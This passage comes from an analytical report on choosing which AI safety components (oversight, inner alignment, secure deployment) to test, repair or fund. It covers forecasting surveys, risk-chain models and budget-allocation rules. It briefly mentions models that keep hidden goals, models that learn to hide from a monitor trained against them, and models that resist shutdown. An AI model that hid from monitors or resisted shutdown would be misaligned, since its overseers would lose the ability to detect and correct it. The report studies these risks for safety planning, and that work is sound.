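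The question about aligned AGI was worth about forty times as much to the experts as to the superforecasters. It resolves as "yes" if no AI system both performs very well on tests of general ability and shows good signs of being aligned. The experts thought a "yes" was about 46% likely, and on average it would make them one and a half times as worried about AI catastrophe. The superforecasters thought it was 34% likely, and it would make them slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind.

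The value of this question about alignment depended on the respondent's other beliefs, just as the value of resolving one component depends on beliefs about the others. But part of the contrast between the groups may come from the question's wording. It combines a claim about capability with a claim about alignment, so a "yes" could mean either that AI had stalled or that it had become powerful and dangerous. A question that applied only if AGI existed would have better tested how much each group cared about alignment.

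The experts' answers are also discouraging for anyone who has to decide soon, because questions that resolve by 2030 scored 0.63% on average, while later ones scored 5.9%. This is one of the few differences in the study that reached statistical significance. No difference between individual questions was significant in either group after a correction for multiple comparisons, and only four to six experts answered each question.

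The study gives some reason to choose questions carefully. For the superforecasters, questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. The best of the popular questions was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and it scored only 0.28%. This is an easy standard to beat, though, because the websites' questions aren't chosen to change people's minds about extinction.

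A companion study by the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. There too, according to McCaslin and colleagues, the sceptics tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the worried group was more likely to value questions about advanced capabilities or successful alignment. This may be because the sceptics saw alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people would probably solve when they needed to. But the same eight superforecasters took part in both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

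The debate hardly changed anyone's mind. By the end, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best questions they found was whether tests before 2030 would show that AI systems could act with dangerous autonomy. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, because most of their disagreement was about what would happen later.

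People who agree that an event matters may disagree about whether it should raise or lower their forecasts. An AI incident is evidence about how dangerous AI is, but it can also change how people respond. In the conditional-trees study, the experts would be nearly twice as worried if AI systems shut many people out of money, votes or services. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the worried group expected to become less worried after a series of AI disasters that killed many people or did great damage, mainly because these might make society take the danger seriously.

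### Several events at once

Scores for single questions do not show how much several events together would move a forecast, since findings can be complements or substitutes. *The promise of conditional forecasting* adds that two questions can be redundant for one person and both essential for another. For example, someone who thinks institutional competence decides how every crisis turns out may learn little from a second crisis, while someone who judges each crisis separately would learn from both.

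McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about every combination of four events, and seven replied. Two of the events are the ones in the last rows of the table that resolve by 2030. The other two are the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and an accident in which AI kills more than a million people and the world responds ineffectively.

Their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to 6.21% if extinction-level pathogens were close to feasible and the deadly accident had also happened, a combination they thought 2.82% likely. Their forecast would be 10.7 times its current level, or about 10%, if all four events happened, and 0.3 times its current level if none did.

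These averages also depend heavily on a few people. One superforecaster had moved from 1% to 4.2% since the main survey, which alone added almost half a percentage point to the average of 0.94%. The task was also hard, and forecasters across the study often began with contradictory answers, implying that extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction. The surveys prompted them to fix such errors, but there is little evidence that even consistent forecasts are accurate several decades ahead.

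### Moving a forecast without changing a decision

A question can score well on this measure and still be useless to a decision maker. The table applies the measure to predicting joint success in the running example, using the conjunctive model.

| Component | Share of the maximum score | Value if L = 4 | Value if L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 11% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Inner alignment | 64% | 0.165 | 0.2 |
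| Secure deployment | 5% | 0 | 0.025 |

At 11%, oversight would have ranked near the top of the institute's list. Yet with L = 4, learning whether oversight holds is worth nothing, because even a finding that it holds would not justify proceeding. The measure ranks the components correctly here, as Lin and colleagues' theorem implies it should. But a funder also needs the threshold to tell whether a study is worth its cost.

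Suppose the superforecasters and the experts each had to decide whether to allow an AI project, treated their forecast of extinction as the project's risk of failure, and used L = 4. Each group should then stop the project if the risk exceeds 20%. The superforecasters would allow it even if all four bad events happened and their forecast rose to about 10%. The experts, now at about 17%, would also allow it, but would stop it if their forecast rose by a quarter, to about 21%.

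A loss only four times the gain is far too small for extinction. If the loss is 99 times the gain (L = 99), the limit is 1%, and the superforecasters, at 0.94%, would change their decision after slightly bad news. The experts, at 17%, would stop the project by default and would allow it only if their forecast fell below 1%. The news that moves a group's forecast most can therefore leave its decision unchanged, while a much smaller change can reverse the decision of people close to the limit.

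The measure is still useful when nobody knows what the decision will be. Researchers can use it to find out what people disagree about and what would surprise them, and to compare questions without agreeing on the stakes. A funder could use it to shortlist questions, then ask what anyone would do differently after learning the answer to each one.

### Sampling the steps of a chain

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist under the pen name Froolow, examines how uncertainty about each step in an argument affects the overall risk. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming that someone invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. When Froolow asked about the overall risk directly,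 the average answer was 23.2%.

Froolow then simulated 5,000 chains. Each multiplied six answers, one for each step, with the respondent chosen at random each time. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to argue that the apparent absence of aliens is not surprising. Slightly more than half of the simulated chains gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's best estimate was 1.6%.

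The results are lopsided because a low probability at one step lowers the whole product, and high probabilities at other steps can't make up for it, since none can exceed 1. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, with even odds and independently of the others. Each step averages 0.6, so the average risk is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. But in about two thirds of cases, at least three steps are low and the risk is 2% or less. In one case in 64, all six steps are high and the risk is 53%.

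If this picture is right, we probably live in one of the safer worlds. But the decision to proceed or hold back depends on the average risk over all the worlds, which is still 4.7%. With L = 29, one should hold back if the risk exceeds 3.3%. Someone who went by the risk in a typical world would proceed, with an expected payoff of about −0.40.

Froolow's 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives very low values much more weight than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the simulated risks was about 9.6%. When each step is sampled independently, uncertainty cannot lower this average, because the average of the products equals the product of the steps' ordinary averages. The 18.7% is higher because Froolow combined the answers to each step differently. The 1.6% is therefore a poor guide to whether to proceed, although the finding that most of the simulated worlds are fairly safe still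 holds.

### Finding out which world we are in

Froolow recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, since the two call for different strategies. This advice is better supported than the headline number. In the example with L = 29, learning which possible world is real would be worth about 0.42, because there is about a two-in-three chance that it would reveal a risk low enough to justify proceeding.

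To see which steps would be most informative, Froolow compared simulated chains with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%. Answers about whether people would have strong incentives to build AGI hardly differed between the two groups, since almost everyone thought such incentives would exist. Answers about whether a misaligned AI could disempower humanity differed much more. The average estimate for this step was 57.0% among all respondents and 75.9% among the self-described experts. Froolow therefore suggests more research on whether people could contain such a system.

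This method is a reasonable way to find where opinions diverge. But its simulated worlds are mixtures of survey answers, so it does not show how anyone could find out which answers are right. If no feasible study could show whether people could contain a hostile AI, that question would currently be worth nothing to a funder, however well it separated safe worlds from dangerous ones.

The method also mixes different people's answers at random, which breaks any link between one person's answers. Someone who is optimistic about alignment may be optimistic about containment for the same reason. In the six-step example, the average risk is 27% instead of 4.7% if the steps all take their high values or all take their low ones. Froolow accepts that the method is vulnerable to this. When readers asked, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers and got an average of about 17.3%, compared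 with 9.6% for the mixed chains. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%.

### Turning the chain around

A more basic objection is to the model's structure, in which catastrophe requires every step to happen, so each doubtful step makes the typical world safer. Froolow looked for published models of AI risk with probabilities and found 11, but these were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it that kept the same structure.

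If survival, rather than catastrophe, requires every step, as Soares argues, the same method makes survival unlikely in the typical simulated world. In the six-step example, the chance of survival would be 2% or less in about two thirds of worlds. Even if respondents are equally uncertain about each step in both cases, whether most simulated worlds come out safe or doomed depends on which outcome the modeller puts at the end of the chain.

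Froolow tested a shorter chain, which merged steps that might not be separate. It produced fewer worlds with a very low risk but left the geometric mean almost unchanged. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on Carlsmith's exact list of steps, but the shorter chain was still a series of steps leading to catastrophe, so the test does not resolve the objection.

In a later analysis, Froolow made a larger change to the structure by letting researchers solve alignment either before or after a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. With the same survey data, the estimated risk from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Froolow concluded that people who study AI risk had put too much effort into refining the probability of each step and too little into asking how the steps fit together.

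## From learning about components to working on them

Most people who work on AI safety are trying to make systems safer, not just to find out whether they are safe. So they also have to choose which component to inspect and repair if it is broken, and which to improve. The best component for either purpose can differ from the best one to test before a go/no-go decision.

### Inspecting in order to repair

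In the go/no-go model, a developer who finds a broken component can only hold back. Lin and colleagues also analyse the case where a manager can repair components one by one. They start with two independent components in series and assume that tests are always right, repairs always work, and repairing both components costs less than a system failure.

Let f be the probability that a component is broken, R the cost of repairing it and F the cost of a system failure. Suppose for now that the other component is sound. Without an inspection, the manager should repair the component if the expected loss from leaving it alone, f × F, exceeds R. The value of an inspection depends on which side of that line the component falls:

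- If f is below R / F, the manager would have left the component alone. The inspection finds a fault with probability f, and repairing it saves F − R, so the inspection is worth f × (F − R).
- If f is above R / F, the manager would have repaired the component anyway. The inspection shows with probability 1 − f that there is no need, which saves R, so it is worth (1 − f) × R.

The value therefore peaks when f equals R / F. The table shows some values for when R is a fifth of F.

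| Probability that the component is broken | Best action without an inspection | Value of inspecting, as a share of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Leave it | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | Leave it | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | Either | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | Repair it | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | Repair it | 0.02 |

A component that is almost certainly broken is hardly worth inspecting, because the manager should just repair it. In the go/no-go model for a series system, by contrast, the component most likely to fail is always at least as valuable to inspect as any other.

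Lin and colleagues show that the same formulas rank the two components correctly even when both may be broken. If their failures are positively correlated, the weaker component is the better one to inspect in more cases. In a parallel system, one working component is enough, so the manager chooses only between making the cheapest repair and doing nothing. The component most likely to work then ranks first for inspection, as in a go/no-go decision.

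Finding that one component is sound can also make it worthwhile to repair another. In a conference paper, Lin and colleagues give an example of two components in series that are broken with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, where a repair costs half as much as a failure, F. A manager who had to repair one without inspecting either should choose the first, but the second is the better one to inspect. Without an inspection, the manager would do nothing, because the expected loss is 0.92 × F and repairing both components would cost F. If the second component turns out to be sound, the manager should repair the first, because the repair costs half of F and leaving it alone has an expected loss of 0.8 × F.

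### When a repair may not exist

Being able to repair components can reverse the go/no-go ranking. In the conjunctive version of the running example, with B = 1 and L = 4, suppose the developer can repair any component for 0.1. The best plan without an inspection is now to repair all three and proceed, for a payoff of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An inspection can help only by avoiding an unnecessary repair, so it is most useful for the component most likely to be sound.

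| Component | Value with no repairs | Value if every component can be repaired for 0.1 | Value if inner alignment cannot be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Inner alignment | 0.165 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Secure deployment | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the developer can still repair oversight and deployment for 0.1 each. Repairing both would raise P only to 0.6, so the developer holds back by default. With probability 0.6, the inspection shows that inner alignment holds, and the developer can then repair the other two components and proceed with a payoff of 0.8. The inspection is therefore worth 0.48, almost three times its value when nothing can be repaired.

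The last column also applies if a repair for inner alignment works only half the time and the developer can't tell whether it has worked. Lin and colleagues assume that repairs to single components always work. They allow for failure only in their analysis of actions on the whole system, where each action has a cost and a chance of failing.

Security faults in current AI systems are closer to the middle column of values. OpenAI, for example, could build stronger isolation once it understood the July break-in. Inner alignment is harder to place. Researchers can train away failures they know how to measure, but nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a hidden goal is gone. If that remains true, developers should inspect deployment mainly to learn what to fix, and use tests of inner alignment mainly to decide whether to proceed.

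### What an improvement does to joint success

To see how much it helps to improve a component, split P according to whether the component holds:

P = pᵢ × (P if it holds) + (1 − pᵢ) × (P if it fails)

If the components are independent, work on component i changes only pᵢ. Each unit increase in pᵢ therefore raises P by the difference between the two values of P in brackets. This difference is Birnbaum's measure, so the measure shows how much an improvement would change P, though it can't show which study would change a decision.

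The difference is P / pᵢ in the conjunctive model and q / (1 − pᵢ) in the disjunctive one, where q is the probability that every component fails. The table also includes the mixed model in which success requires deployment and either oversight or inner alignment.

| Component | Conjunctive | Disjunctive | Deployment as a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Inner alignment | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
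| Secure deployment | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

In the conjunctive model, raising the probability of inner alignment by one percentage point raises P by 0.855 points. In the mixed model, the same increase raises P by less than a tenth of a point, because oversight would catch most of the failures that better inner alignment prevents. In that model, a point of progress on deployment raises P about ten times as much as a point of progress on inner alignment.

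These figures assume that a point of progress takes the same effort for every component, which is unlikely. A component at 0.95 has only five points left to gain, and the last few may take a great deal of effort.

### Comparing gains that cost different amounts

Suppose a funder has a little more money to spend. In the conjunctive model, P is the product of the components' probabilities, so raising any one of them by 10% of its current value raises P by 10%. The funder should therefore choose the component whose probability rises by the largest proportion per extra dollar. Once that proportional gain falls to match another component's, the funder should split further money between the two so that their gains per dollar stay equal.

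*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) illustrates this with a project that has two independent requirements, one with a 20% chance of being met and the other with a 40% chance. Raising the first chance to 35% is worth as much as raising the second to 70%, even though the second increase is twice as large in percentage points. Either change raises the project's chance of success from 8% to 14%.

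In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) work out the best way to divide a fixed budget when humanity must survive several independent risks. In their model, each dollar spent on a risk raises the probability of surviving it by a constant amount, which they call the risk's addressability. The funder should start with the risk that has the lowest ratio of survival probability to addressability. Spending raises that ratio, and when it reaches the next lowest, the funder should fund both risks.

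This rule shows how strong the case for the weakest component is. In the running example, oversight has a probability of 0.9 and inner alignment 0.6, so a point of progress on inner alignment is worth 1.5 times as much as one on oversight. Oversight would be the better choice only if a researcher could make more than 1.5 times as many points of progress on it for the same effort. For deployment, the threshold is about 1.6. Two research problems could easily differ by more than that in how well they respond to effort. A pessimist who puts inner alignment at 0.2 has a much stronger reason to work on it, since the threshold for oversight would then be 4.5.

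When every component is fairly likely to hold, improving the weakest does only a little more good than improving another. In a forum discussion of the study, Elga calculates that if two survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the lower one does 10% more good than an equal improvement to the higher one. At 80% and 99%, it does about 24% more. A reader had pointed out that one example problem in the experiment had much worse odds, with an overall survival probability below 0.1%.

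People seem to handle these choices badly, though two research teams found opposite mistakes. Elga and colleagues asked people to divide $100 million between three risks. The 2,072 participants who passed an attention check spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. Showing people the multiplying effect of each investment did not improve their choices. In nine experiments by Lewis and colleagues, a total of 3,653 participants put too much weight on the weaker requirement. People even preferred raising a 20% chance by 15 points to raising a 40% chance by 34 points, even though the second option would have given a better overall chance.

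The difference may come from the tasks. People dividing a budget often spread it evenly by habit, while people who must choose between two requirements may look for the bigger obstacle. Lewis and colleagues found that their effect disappeared when they presented the same options as separate lotteries rather than as ways to improve one project. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers complete plans for spending the budget, each with its effect on overall risk. A research funder could do the same by estimating P for each set of grants it might make.

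### Advice from research on extinction risks

The same arithmetic appears in research on human extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does. Extinction happens only if the threat gets through all three, so its probability is

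p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that prevention fails, g is the probability that response fails given that prevention has, and e is the probability that resilience fails given that both of the others have. In this report's terms, success is disjunctive.

Halving any of the three factors halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor a given budget could halve the most times. A factor close to 100% may be a poor target because it can be very hard to reduce to 50%. For example, if a large asteroid hit the Earth, little could stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

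This qualifies the advice to work on the strongest component when success needs only one. In the disjunctive version of the running example, a point of progress on deployment is worth eight times as much as a point on inner alignment. But a point on deployment removes a fifth of its remaining chance of failure, while a point on inner alignment removes only a fortieth. If halving the chance of failure is equally hard for both components, neither has an advantage.

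The case for working on the weakest component in the conjunctive model is more robust. Suppose each unit of effort removes a tenth of a component's remaining chance of failure. In the disjunctive model, the funder's choice of component then makes no difference. In the conjunctive model, the next unit raises P by about 6.7% if it goes to inner alignment, 1.1% if to oversight and 0.5% if to deployment.

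Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives a rule for dividing a global budget between extinction risks. As quoted in *A critique of The Precipice*, the rule is that each risk should receive resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. The critique objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, even though he admits that it is a key parameter.

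How one measures a contribution to total risk also matters. In the running example, inner alignment accounts for 73% of the sum of the three failure probabilities. But making inner alignment certain would raise P by 0.342, while making oversight certain would raise it by only 0.057. The first gain is six times the second, although inner alignment is only four times as likely to fail as oversight. If the funder divided the budget in proportion to these gains, inner alignment would receive 80%. Elga notes that Ord discusses this effect in an appendix, and that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

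Ord's rule and Elga and colleagues' rule can give very different advice because they suit different kinds of returns. Spending in proportion to risk makes sense if each doubling of the budget for a risk removes the same share of it. The first dollars spent on any risk then do a lot of good, so every risk should get some money. If returns are constant and a dollar buys equal progress on either component, all the money should go to inner alignment until it is as likely to hold as oversight.

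### Reasons to work on something else

A funder who accepts the conjunctive model may still have good reasons not to work on the weakest component. The most important is probably low tractability. If nobody knows how to make progress on inner alignment, its low probability of success is a reason for concern but not a reason to spend money on it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that the most concerning risk is not necessarily the most valuable one to work on. However, low tractability is often a guess, so it may be worth funding a small project to test it before giving up on a component.

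Tractability also includes whether developers would use the result. Suppose a new training method would raise the probability of inner alignment by ten points but make models less capable, so there is only a 30% chance that developers will adopt it. The expected gain is three points. A method that adds five points and has no downside for developers would be better, even if it is scientifically less impressive.

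Comparative advantage can change which component a single researcher should work on. Suppose a security engineer could add one point to deployment or half a point to inner alignment. The first would raise P by 0.54 points and the second by about 0.43, so she should stay in security even if she agrees that inner alignment is the weakest component. A funder with no specialism has less reason to stay with one component, because it can hire people with different skills.

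Diminishing returns are a reason to spread a large budget across components. If each unit of effort removes a tenth of a component's remaining chance of failure, the funder should put about 13 units into inner alignment before giving anything to oversight. A funder that can afford only five units should spend them all on inner alignment, while one with a hundred should support all three components. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly think that, for extinction risks, it is best to fund all three layers only if the total budget is fairly large.

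They also warn that their analysis ignores interactions between layers. In a pandemic, travel restrictions might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment. In alignment, a technique such as training against a monitor's warnings might improve a model's behaviour while teaching it to hide from the monitor. Such a technique would look better than it is if we measured only its effect on inner alignment.

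Some work strengthens several components at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of better global governance, which could improve all three of their layers, though they leave open whether this is more effective than tackling specific risks. In the conjunctive model, proportional gains add up, so if better management at an AI developer raised each of the three probabilities by 2% of its current value, P would rise by about 6%, as much as if one component had improved by 6%. Work on a common cause can therefore be worthwhile even if its effect on each component is too small to attract a specialist.

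### Choosing a backup

When protections can replace each other, a funder can also add a new one. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances from the existing ones, even if they fail more often.

Suppose the existing technique and a second one each fail with probability 0.1. If their failures are as correlated as the errors of the leading AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, both fail with probability 0.06. Replacing the second technique with a cruder one that fails three times as often, with probability 0.3, but independently of the first, would halve the probability of joint failure to 0.03.

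The advice applies only to protections that really are backups. If success required both techniques to work, the crude technique would be a much worse choice than the correlated one, with P at 0.63 instead of 0.86. A funder who is unsure whether oversight can make up for bad goals is therefore also unsure whether to pay for diversity or reliability.

Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve. If models trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown, developers would benefit from having another training method ready that makes this less likely. A reserve method does not have to be good enough to adopt today, so a test that compares it only with current practice could undervalue it. But someone has to develop it far enough that developers can switch to it in time.

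### Work that pays only if others succeed

In the conjunctive model, progress on one component is worth less when the others are unlikely to hold. A low P therefore weakens the case for spending money on alignment work rather than something unrelated. It doesn't change how the components compare, because it reduces the value of work on all of them in the same proportion.

Soares suspects that technical researchers know their own field is in bad shape but imagine that policy is under control, while policy people make the opposite mistake. This is only his impression, but such a mistake would have large effects. Suppose that technical work and policy each have a 30% chance of succeeding, and that people judge their own field correctly but put the other's chance at 90%. Everyone then thinks the chance that both succeed is 27%, when it is really 9%. They also think a percentage-point gain in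 their own field is worth three times as much as one in the other, when the two are worth the same.

Each side would therefore be too optimistic about the outcome and too reluctant to help the other. They could correct this by exchanging estimates and deferring to each other about their respective fields. But specialists may be too gloomy about their own field because they see its problems every day, so deferring to them completely could make everyone too pessimistic.

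A go/no-go decision makes the value of progress on each component depend even more on the others. With L = 4, no one should proceed unless P exceeds 0.8. Raising inner alignment from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring P only to about 0.77, and raising oversight and deployment to 0.97 each would bring it only to about 0.56, so neither programme alone would change the decision. Both together would raise P to about 0.85 and give proceeding an expected payoff of about 0.23. If separate funders wait for each other to go first, neither programme may happen.

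This gives funders a reason to tell each other their plans, and perhaps to make some grants conditional on progress elsewhere. Work with no immediate effect on the decision still deserves consideration, because later work can build on it. When the default is to proceed, progress depends less on a joint plan. With L = 0.5, raising inner alignment by ten points is worth about 0.13 by itself.

The all-or-nothing assumption may also be too strict. The management researchers Adner and Feiler study innovations that need several partners to deliver, and note that an innovator can often keep some value even if a partner fails. The same can be true of alignment research. Better oversight may catch mistakes in current models even if it never helps make a much more capable system safe, and better security protects customers' data whatever goals the model has. If two projects would contribute equally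 to joint success, a funder should prefer the one that would still be useful if the other components failed.

### Research choices in different situations

Disagreements about research priorities may therefore have little to do with how likely each component is to hold. Two people can agree that inner alignment is the weakest component, and one can still choose to work on security because she thinks deployment is a bottleneck or because she can make the most progress there. Over the next few releases, security faults may be the most common problem and the easiest to repair, which is a good reason to inspect deployment often. For much more capable systems, the case for work on inner alignment and oversight depends on whether the two can replace each other and whether anyone can find a way to make progress.

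| Situation | Research choice |
|---|---|
| Every component must hold, and progress costs about the same on each | Work on the weakest component |
| Every component must hold, but the weakest hardly responds to effort | Work where effort buys the largest proportional gain |
| One component is enough, and failures are independent | Work on the component whose chance of failure is cheapest to halve |
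| One component is enough, but existing protections tend to fail together | Develop a backup that fails for different reasons |
| One component has no substitute, and the others back each other up | Work on the bottleneck unless progress there is very expensive |
| A component is probably broken and cheap to repair | Repair it without inspecting it first |
| A component cannot be repaired, and good news about it would justify proceeding | Test it before paying to repair the others |
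| No single improvement would change the decision | Fund several components together, or choose work that is useful anyway |
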